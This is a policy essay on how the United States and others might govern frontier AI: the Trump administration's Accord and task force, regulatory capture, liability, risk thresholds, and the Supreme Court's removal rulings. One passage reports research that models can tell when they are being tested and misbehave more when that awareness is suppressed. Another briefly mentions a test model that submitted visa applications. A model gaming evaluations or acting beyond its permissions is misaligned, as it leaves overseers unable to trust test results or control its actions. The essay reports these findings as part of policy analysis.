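Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not prescribe a single testing method. It also has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump has called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). CNA reports that on 3 December the signatories committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

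The external auditor has to establish whether a company's controls operate "as intended". A company whose controls are intended to do very little could still get a good report. The minimum standards might prevent this, but they are the companies' own internal standards.

None of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public. This weakens the argument that the Accord is democratic. Voters can punish a president for trusting the companies too much only if they know how the companies performed, and under the Accord they may not find out until something goes wrong.

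Jay Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force responsible for the government's own work. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to Hindustan Times, the members also include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

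*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force's 120 days began on 15 October, when it adopted its charter. Its report is therefore due on 12 February 2027. Hindustan Times describes a broad remit that includes risks to energy, transport, finance and the water supply, as well as civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards.

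At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, and Michael is to build a system for reporting incidents.

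This arrangement has some of the advantages that supporters of elected control want. One small group can bring together intelligence, defence and consumer protection, and everyone knows whom it works for. But nothing published at the time of Trump's announcement gave the group power to enforce the Accord. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that it also lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress.

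### A cabinet department under Sanders and Casar

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want far stricter AI rules than Trump does, but their bill would also leave the main regulator under the president. The Associated Press reports that the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Heads of federal departments normally sit in the cabinet, and the president can dismiss them at any time.

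The department would write safety rules, and development of the most advanced systems would stop until they were in place. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Employees at several leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have endorsed the bill.

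The permanent ban is a very direct form of elected control, because Congress itself would decide that nobody may build such a system. A later president could not lift the ban without a new law. The temporary pause has less protection, since a president who disliked it could appoint a secretary to write weak rules quickly and then approve whatever companies submitted. The same department would regulate very differently under Sanders than under Trump. Supporters of elected control would accept this as the result of an election, but a developer deciding whether to pay for years of safety work might wait to see who wins.

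### Accountability without dismissal

Dismissal is only one way to hold a regulator to account, and elections give voters only blunt control over it. Voters choose a president based on taxes, immigration, wars and many other issues besides AI. Trump also cannot run for a third term, so voters unhappy with his handling of AI can punish only his party.

Congress can keep much of its control by giving the regulator a narrow mandate, such as enforcing a ban on models that help non-experts make biological weapons. If the regulator then blocked models over their effect on jobs, a court could stop it.

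Reporting duties make it easier to tell whether the regulator is working well. When British inflation is more than one percentage point away from its target, the governor of the Bank of England has to write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and saying what the Bank will do about it. An AI regulator has no monthly number comparable to inflation, but it could publish how many models it delayed, how long its reviews took and how often outside experts who repeated its tests got a different result. It could also report incidents involving models it had approved.

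In hearings, legislators can question the regulator about those figures, and they can question the companies too. In *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), Engadget expects the newly elected Democratic majorities to investigate what technology companies have done over the past two years. A hearing cannot reverse a decision, but Congress can then cut the regulator's budget or pass a new law.

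The Congressional Review Act of 1996 already gives Congress a faster way to cancel a new federal rule, which requires simple majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. Congress could use the act against a new safety threshold, but probably not against a decision on one company's model, because the act excludes rules that apply only to particular parties.

Britain has an emergency override that could also cover individual decisions. The Treasury can give the Bank of England orders on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but an order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it. No government has used this power. It gives elected politicians the last word, and the public vote makes it politically risky for them to use it as a favour.

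An American version would need one change, which is to treat orders to stop a model differently from orders to release one. A mistaken 28-day order to stop a model does limited damage, but a mistaken 28-day order to release one may be impossible to undo, since people can copy a model whose files are public. The president could therefore be allowed to stop a model at once, while an order to release one that had failed its tests would take effect only after Congress agreed. This would give the country a single decision-maker in a crisis without making waivers easy, if the courts allowed Congress to limit the president's power in this way.

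These devices answer the practical complaint that nobody could correct an insulated regulator, but they would not satisfy someone who believes that every official with this much power must be removable at will. Tucker's doubt about the tools is harder to answer, because more reporting would not make an unreliable test reliable.

### Stigler's theory of capture

The capture objection applies even to a regulator with a perfect mandate. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally seek out regulation themselves and that officials design and run it mainly for the industries' benefit. The usual view at the time was that governments created regulators to protect the public and that some later strayed from that purpose.

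Stigler began by noting that a government can help an industry by paying subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products or fixing prices. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

A few companies share the gains from such favours, while the losses fall on almost everyone. Suppose a weaker testing rule would save five AI developers $100 million each, and the extra risk would cost each of 340 million Americans $2. The country would lose $680 million to save the companies $500 million. Each company could sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars lobbying for the rule, but someone who stood to lose $2 would have little reason to spend an afternoon opposing it.

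Politicians need votes and campaign money, and an organised industry can supply both. Voters could punish a politician who backed a rule that helped the industry, but they would have to learn about the rule and care about it more than everything else on the ballot. Stigler tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. States with more farm trucks generally allowed heavier loads, and states where trucks competed more closely with the railways tended to set tighter limits.

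Stigler's account of capture was mainly about votes and money. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises other accounts, which add the industry's superior knowledge, the movement of staff between regulators and companies, and influence over which subjects get attention. An AI regulator would need developers to give it access to models, explain strange results and warn it about new techniques. Its staff could gradually come to see problems as the developers do, even if nobody bribed them.

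Insulating a regulator from voters could increase developers' influence over it. A minister hears from developers, but also from unions, churches, parents and local newspapers, especially after a scandal. These other groups have little to offer a technical regulator, which cannot use their votes and doesn't need their data, while developers still talk to it every week. Insulation also prevents politicians from interfering, which is the crudest but most powerful way the companies might have been opposed.

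Marver Bernstein, a political scientist, had made much the same argument in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He described regulators that begin with public support and enthusiasm, lose both once the original crisis fades, and come to protect the industry. He thought their independence from the president left them without a political ally when the industry pushed back.

### Ferguson's warning and the alternative of general law

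Ferguson is the most powerful American official now making the capture argument. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked that competition law allow rival developers to coordinate a slower pace. Ferguson, who said he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, responded that people should be suspicious of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption from competition law. He accused them of seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Baker Botts reports that he has also warned of an anti-competitive "moat", meaning that costly safety rules could keep out new rivals.

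Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposal. Cohere's models compete with Anthropic's, so Gomez also has an interest in the outcome, but a smaller competitor is well placed to notice a rule that favours large companies.

Paul Winfree, a budget official in Trump's first White House, combined the capture and accountability arguments in 2024. In the National Review article *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*, he attacked the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. He objected that Congress had neither created nor funded the institute, and that leading technology companies were now asking Congress to make it permanent. He called their request "classic regulatory capture" because the companies were choosing their own regulator.

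These critics can point to laws that already apply to every industry, such as consumer law, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC can bring a case if a developer advertises that its model refuses to help with hacking but knows that the model often complies. Ferguson has said that the agency focuses on companies whose products don't do what their marketing promises, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

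Competition law deals with mergers, collusion and the abuse of monopoly power. Ferguson calls the competition among developers "pretty ferocious" and worries more about the suppliers of their chips, energy and construction. Liability law lets victims sue a careless developer.

General law has advantages over a specialised regulator. Judges hear cases from many industries, so they don't depend on AI companies for information, prestige or future jobs. Under general law, start-ups don't need a licence before they begin. Liability can also make developers use what they know about their own models, so officials don't have to work out which precautions are best. In a lawsuit, the victims' lawyers can demand internal documents that a regulator friendly to the industry might never request.

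The administration is moving in this direction. Ferguson has opened an FTC investigation into several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts reports that the Super Intelligence Force is considering how to use existing liability laws to hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

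### Proving capture

Stigler's theory is a weak argument for elected control, because the people trading favours in it are largely elected politicians. State legislatures set the truck weight limits he studied. The Treasury's plan for an AI regulator stalled in August after technology executives took their concerns to the president, and no insulated agency was involved. If concentrated interests win because voters pay little attention, a regulator that doesn't need votes or campaign money might resist them better than an elected politician.

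The history of Stigler's airline example also complicates his theory. Congress voted in 1978 to phase out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares, although most large airlines had opposed the change. Alfred Kahn, whom President Jimmy Carter had appointed to lead the board, had already begun loosening its rules. An industry's hold over its regulator can therefore be broken, but in this case it took a president and Congress, which gives some support to critics who want politicians to remain able to intervene.

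Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), object that people often claim regulatory capture with too little evidence. They ask anyone who makes the claim to explain what policy would have served the public, show that the actual policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

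Winfree's case meets only part of this test. The companies' letter to Congress is good evidence of what they wanted. But the institute could not block a model or license a developer, and Winfree did not identify a decision in which it had put the companies' interests ahead of the public's. Companies may support a regulator because they expect to control it, fear a stricter one, or want protection from a reckless competitor, and the letter is consistent with all three motives.

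Ferguson's warning concerns rules that don't exist yet, so nobody can prove it in this way. Lawmakers can reasonably design a law to guard against capture, for instance by exempting small developers, but a prediction of it doesn't show that the rule would do more harm than good.

Patterns that look like capture can have other causes. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter used a mathematical model of drug approval to show that a regulator with no bias towards industry may still favour established companies, because it knows more about them. An AI regulator might likewise approve a model more quickly from a developer with a record of ten accurate safety reports than from a newcomer. The newcomer would suffer whether or not the regulator was biased, but if it was not, replacing its staff would not help, whereas letting newcomers pay for extra independent tests might.

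Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regime, from weak capture, in which companies reduce the benefits of regulation but the public still gains. A regulator that gave large developers too much time to fix problems, yet still caught models that helped people make weapons, would be only weakly captured, so abolishing it would be a mistake.

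### The limits of acting after harm

General law mostly works by making companies pay after something goes wrong. Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), compared this approach with safety rules that apply in advance. Liability works well when companies know more about a risk than the government does, and it saves money because courts act only when harm occurs. Advance rules work better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it has a good chance of never being sued.

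Suppose that a precaution costs a developer $c$ and reduces the chance of a catastrophe from $p$ to $q$. The catastrophe would cause harm $H$, but the developer can lose no more than its total value $A$. If victims have a chance $s$ of proving their case, the developer saves money by taking the precaution only when

$$(p-q)\, s \min(H, A) > c.$$

A precaution that costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 billion to society, so a developer ought to take it. But a developer worth $50 billion would reduce its own expected loss by only $50 million if victims were certain to win in court, and by $25 million if they won half the time. A company the size of Google has enough to lose for the threat of liability to work, but a smaller developer may not, even if its model is just as dangerous.

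Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to cover the larger risk, so developers would pay for that risk while they could still afford to. If the same type of failure caused 100 small accidents for every $1 trillion catastrophe, each small accident would add $10 billion in punitive damages.

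Weil's proposal would require a jury to estimate how close an accident came to a catastrophe, which is at least as hard as setting a safety threshold. The Supreme Court also suggested in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm. If the small accident did $10 million of damage, the extra $10 billion would be a thousand times that. And some catastrophes may happen without smaller accidents first.

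The FTC can act before a disaster, but its tools are limited. Under its general powers, it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, though it can if the company later breaks an FTC order. Deception cases also depend on what a company has promised, so a developer can reduce its exposure by promising less. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy on chatbots that secretly favour an ideology, according to Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026). The public can learn little from a chatbot's political leanings about whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

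Competition law can discourage caution. Plaintiffs have sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Several experts told Reuters that existing law allows companies to cooperate against catastrophic risks, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a developer to avoid discussing such cooperation with competitors.

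General law is also more open to political influence than it appears. The Justice Department's task force can ask federal prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. One of its jobs is to advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". The president can now remove the FTC's chairman at will, and the chairman helps lead the president's AI task force. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue without the White House's permission, but generally only after a violation or an injury.

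## Whether setting a safety threshold is a technical decision

Delegation is easiest to defend when the delegate answers a factual question. If legislators have already set a limit on what they will tolerate, voters lose little by letting experts determine which AI models exceed it. Whether a model gives "serious" help in making a biological weapon is only partly a factual question, because someone must first decide what counts as serious, and they can't determine that by testing.

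### The steps in a threshold

Setting a threshold takes at least five decisions.

| Step | The question for a model that might help make a biological weapon | Mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | Does the limit cover only deaths, or also injuries and economic damage? | Value judgement |
| How much risk is acceptable | What added chance of an attack should the public bear? | Value judgement |
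| What evidence shows the risk | How often do people attempt attacks, how often would they succeed unaided, and how much does the model help? | Measurement |
| What test result stands for it | Which score on which test means too much help? | Measurement |
| What margin to leave | How far below the limit must a result fall, given that the test could be wrong? | Both |

A value judgement can look technical when it is expressed as a number. American AI laws define a catastrophe partly by its number of casualties, and no experiment could have shown legislators whether 50 or 100 was the right threshold. An early version of California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large frontier developers publish their safety plans, set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A later Assembly analysis shows that by September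 2025 it was more than 50. New York made almost the same change to its RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Deciding which harms count also means deciding what to compare a model with. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft, counts help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". A developer could argue that its model adds nothing because a competitor's released model already gives the same help. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which followed in July, keeps this phrase but weakens the developer's argument, because its specific exemption for publicly accessible information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model.

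Choosing a safety margin is partly a technical decision and partly a value judgment. Statisticians can estimate how wrong a test might be, but someone must still weigh the safe models that a stricter margin would block against the dangerous ones that a looser margin would let through. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid value judgments, because they have to decide how much evidence is enough. They should demand more evidence before declaring a drug free of poison than before declaring a batch of belt buckles free of defects.

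### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a law allows a model to add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. People make two attempts a year, and without AI each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success.

Let $C$ be the cap, $n$ the number of attempts a year, $p$ the chance that an unaided attempt succeeds, and $m$ the number of times likelier the model makes success. When the chances are this small, the model adds about $np(m-1)$ to the yearly risk, so the law allows

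$$m \le 1 + \frac{C}{np}.$$

Here $C/(np)$ is 5, so the regulator can approve a model that makes each attempt up to six times likelier to succeed.

If other experts put the unaided chance at 1 in 10,000, the same law would let a model multiply an attacker's chances by at most 1.5. A model that tripled those chances would add 4 in 100,000 to the yearly risk on the lower estimate, which is well within the cap, but 4 in 10,000 on the higher estimate, which is four times the cap. The two groups of experts agree about the model and accept the law's cap on risk, but whether the developer can release the model depends on whose estimate of the unaided chance is used.

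Counting attacks can't settle a dispute over how likely an attack is to succeed. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without a success. Two attempts a year for 50 years would give only 100. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions like this "trans-scientific" because they are about facts but science cannot answer them. One of his examples was the genetic effects of a radiation dose so low that researchers would need about 8 billion mice to detect them.

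The number of attempts is also uncertain, and a model could raise it by leading more people to think they might succeed. If attempts doubled to four a year, the limit under the lower estimate would fall from sixfold to threefold. Under the higher estimate, a model that doubled attempts could not meet the cap, because the extra attempts alone would add 2 in 10,000.

### Why the measurements are contested

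The regulator also has to find out how much a model helps, which training compute measures poorly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this comes to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. A regulator that looked only at compute would have missed R1, which DeepSeek made from V3 with relatively little further training and released in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models, on mathematics and coding tests.

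A fixed compute threshold also becomes more lenient over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, developers would need only $10^{25}$ FLOP to match a model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP about 27 months earlier. A developer can also "distil" a large model by training a smaller one on its outputs, which takes much less compute. The original New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act covered some distilled models for this reason.

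A capability test can also become less useful as models improve. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Jasper Götting and colleagues asked expert virologists and AI models to solve practical laboratory problems. The experts averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. When a model outscores the experts, its developer can't use this test to show that the model is harmless. The regulator still needs another test to find out whether a beginner could make a weapon with the model's help.

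Trials with volunteers come closer to measuring $m$. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and those who had only the internet scored 25%. If this ratio of about 2.5 carried over to real attacks, the regulator in the example would approve the model using the lower estimate of the unaided chance and block it using the higher one. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's own threshold, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

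Someone with a good written plan is still far from having a working weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

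If the limit is 1.5, the margin matters, because the models pass when the regulator uses the best estimate and fail when it uses the top of the interval. If the limit is six, they pass either way. The regulator also can't use the trial to clear any current model, because developers have released much stronger ones since mid-2025.

Scores also depend on how testers run a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *Why Benchmarking Is Hard* (2025) that GPT-5's score on a standard coding test could change by up to 11% when testers used different software to connect the model to its tools. The number of attempts matters too. A model that succeeds at a forbidden task 1% of the time looks fairly safe in a single attempt, but someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. A pass mark therefore has to specify the software, the computing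 power and the number of attempts, and a regulator could make the same model pass or fail by changing them.

Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues used 1,000 transcripts to study whether models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro could identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, according to its 2025 system card. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem. A regulator with a reassuring test result would still have to judge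 whether the model had behaved better because it detected the test.

### Who may change the numbers

In the EU, the Commission can change the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold through a delegated act, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within a few months. Models above the threshold are presumed to pose systemic risk, but developers can contest this with evidence about what their model can do, and the Commission can also designate models as posing systemic risk itself, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

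The Commission can amend the threshold for a purpose that sounds technical but isn't quite about safety. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (European Commission, 2024) explains that updates should ensure the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by mid-2025. Raising the threshold would narrow the list to the most advanced models again, but the models removed would be as dangerous as before.

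The Commission has already changed another threshold through a less formal process. Its guidelines of 18 July 2025 set $10^{23}$ FLOP as the level at which a model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose. Its earlier working paper had suggested $10^{22}$, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows. The Commission didn't have to give Parliament a chance to object to this tenfold increase, although courts don't have to follow the guidelines.

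California and New York both set their threshold at $10^{26}$ operations and leave changes largely to their legislatures. California's Department of Technology will review SB 53's definitions every year from January 2027, according to PolicyRisk, but a California Legislature analysis says only that the department may offer guidance to legislators. Another California Legislature analysis includes a statement that the Attorney General can adjust the law's scope, which appears to describe an earlier draft. In 2024, California considered delegating more. Proposed amendments to SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, would have let a state agency update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill.

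New York has given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But the act itself sets the $10^{26}$ figure, as the New York State Senate text shows, and an agency normally can't change a statutory definition by rule.

The June House draft uses the same $10^{26}$ threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 people dying or suffering serious injury, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of model behaviour. Each year, the director of CAISI would recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but only Congress could adopt them. The draft doesn't require the director to review the casualty and damage figures.

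The draft gives the Commerce Secretary more freedom over how developers assess these risks. The secretary could issue regulations on "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. This power would expire after three years.

The FRONTIER Act would let an under secretary of commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The under secretary would have to consider factors including improvements in algorithms, which let developers build an equally dangerous model with less compute and are therefore a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a small developer trained a dangerous model with $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it.

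### Who ends up setting the risk limit

A common proposal gives the regulator operational independence like the Bank of England's, with legislators setting the risk limit and the regulator designing the test. In the worked example, the legislature would write the cap of 1 in 10,000 into law, and the regulator would work out which models meet it. Voters could punish legislators for choosing a bad cap, while politicians would have no say in individual test results.

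Critics object that the regulator ends up setting both. Suppose the unaided chance of success is really 1 in 10,000, but the regulator adopts the lower estimate and approves a model that raises the chance sixfold. The model would add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly risk, ten times what the legislature allowed. The regulator might have made an honest mistake, or it might have picked the estimate that let it approve a popular model. Outsiders would struggle to tell which, because the evidence can't show which estimate is right.

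This objection is even stronger when legislators leave the limit vague. The American laws and bills specify how severe a catastrophe must be, but not how likely it must be for the risk to count as "material". Under both House texts, risk mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose medical research with a model would save 1,000 lives a year, and an attack with its help would kill 100,000 people. If the regulator weighed all lives equally, this test would allow the model to raise the yearly chance of an attack by up to one percentage point, a hundred times the cap in the worked example.

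Under both House texts, a private verifier would make the first judgement about whether a developer had reached an acceptable level of risk. Knowing how to test a model does not qualify a verifier to weigh the benefits of new medicines against the risk of deaths in an attack. Legislators would have kept control over which companies the law covers but handed over the more important decision of how much risk to accept.

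Something similar happened with nuclear power. Congress required "adequate protection" of the public without saying how much risk that allowed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose a number itself in 1986. *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants* said that, for people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from other accidents. This worked out at about 5 in 10 million a year. The commission consulted the public before adopting the goal, but Congress never voted on the figure.

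Legislators have a reasonable case for keeping AI safety laws vague at first. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier models safe, and adding specific rules as regulators learn more. They argue that the risks are poorly understood and that detailed rules would quickly go out of date. But someone still has to decide what "safe" means until those rules exist. Under their approach, developers would interpret the principle first, and regulators and outside reviewers would then judge whether the developers had done enough.

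Congress has also caused problems by being too specific. In 1958 it banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. As chemists learned to detect much smaller traces, the ban came to cover risks that hardly anyone worried about. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the ban and required a "reasonable certainty" that they would cause no harm. A permanent AI test in a statute would probably become outdated sooner than the ban did. A cap on added risk would last longer because it doesn't depend on any particular test.

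The division of labour can still work if legislators also control how the regulator handles disputed evidence. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, suggested a way to do this in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). It wanted agencies to separate assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it, although it did not think this required separate organisations. It also wanted agencies to write guidelines in advance for filling gaps in the evidence, so that officials could not choose whichever assumption suited a particular case.

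An AI law could require the regulator to use the more cautious estimate whenever qualified experts disagree. In the worked example, this rule would set the limit at 1.5 and block the threefold model, which would pose less than half of the permitted risk if the lower estimate were correct. Legislators might decide that this is too strict and choose a middle estimate, but they would at least be voting on the trade-off. Developers would lobby over the rule, as they would over any other part of the law.

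Guidelines will still not anticipate every dispute. When they don't, the regulator could publish its result under each serious estimate and say whether its decision depends on which estimate it uses. If so, the legislature could have a short period to choose an estimate, with the model off the market until then.

The FRONTIER Act has a weaker version of this safeguard. Before making a final finding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary would have to apply any relevant assessment methods he had published. But the Act's emergency procedure doesn't require him to publish any, and he could overrule the under secretary responsible for AI security. If he had to publish the methods in advance, outsiders could check whether he had applied them the same way to every company.

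## What the law allows

Clear rules for handling disputed evidence won't help a regulator who can be dismissed for following them. In the United States, the president can now dismiss the heads of almost any agency that might block an AI model. The European Union can protect a regulator better, but its courts limit an agency's discretion. The British Parliament can give a regulator any protection it chooses, but a later Parliament can remove it.

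### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Slaughter*

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission, two years into a seven-year term. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt's one-line letter gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary.

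In 1926, in a case about a postmaster, the Supreme Court held that presidents could dismiss executive officials. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate, deciding that the Federal Trade Commission was different because its work was mostly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and used none of the president's executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies whose leaders the president could not dismiss over policy.

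In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone. The officials who help him are using his power, so he must be able to remove them. Roberts cited the First Congress, which accepted in 1789 that the president could dismiss heads of departments. He also concluded that the FTC's main activities are all executive: it writes binding rules, judges violations in its own proceedings, and sues companies in federal court. He added that agencies outside the president's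 control tend to fall under the influence of Congress. He quoted Elena Kagan's *Presidential Administration* in support, although Kagan joined the dissent.

In that dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the Constitution has no clause on dismissing officials and leaves the question to Congress and the president, who had agreed on independent agencies for well over a century. Presidents still influenced these agencies by choosing their chairs and shaping their budgets. She also warned that other safeguards depend on removal protection. Without it, a president could cut long terms short and undermine party-balance rules by dismissing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty. The FTC had only Republican commissioners left by then, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

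An AI regulator that set binding thresholds, licensed developers or ordered shutdowns would almost certainly fall under the ruling. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. Sotomayor's list of agencies likely to lose their protection includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which may be the closest American model for a body that licenses a dangerous technology.

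Congress could still put removal protection in an AI bill, but this might backfire. When the Court has found such a clause unconstitutional, it has usually struck out only that clause and kept the rest of the law. Legislators who agreed to strong powers because the regulator would be independent could end up giving those powers to the president. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, pointed out that Congress would struggle to take them back, because the president could veto the bill.

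The ruling leaves room for a body that only investigates and informs. Roberts accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and the law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), lists agencies of the legislative branch among the possible exceptions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, already works this way. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term.

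A congressional office like the Government Accountability Office could test AI models and publish the results, and the White House could not suppress them. But it could not block a release. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the head of the accountability office decide on binding budget cuts, because he answered to Congress and deciding on the cuts was an executive power. It is uncertain whether such an office could force developers to hand over unreleased models.

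### Why the Federal Reserve is different

The president can remove a governor of the Federal Reserve only "for cause". In August 2025 the head of a federal housing agency accused Governor Lisa Cook of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed. Five days later Trump sent her a dismissal letter, the first attempt to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook denied the allegations and sued, and a district court let her stay in office during the case.

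In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to leave Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve Board, mainly for procedural reasons. An officer with a fixed term and for-cause protection has a right to notice and a hearing before dismissal, though the hearing can be short and in writing. Trump had not given Cook an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond or a deadline for doing so.

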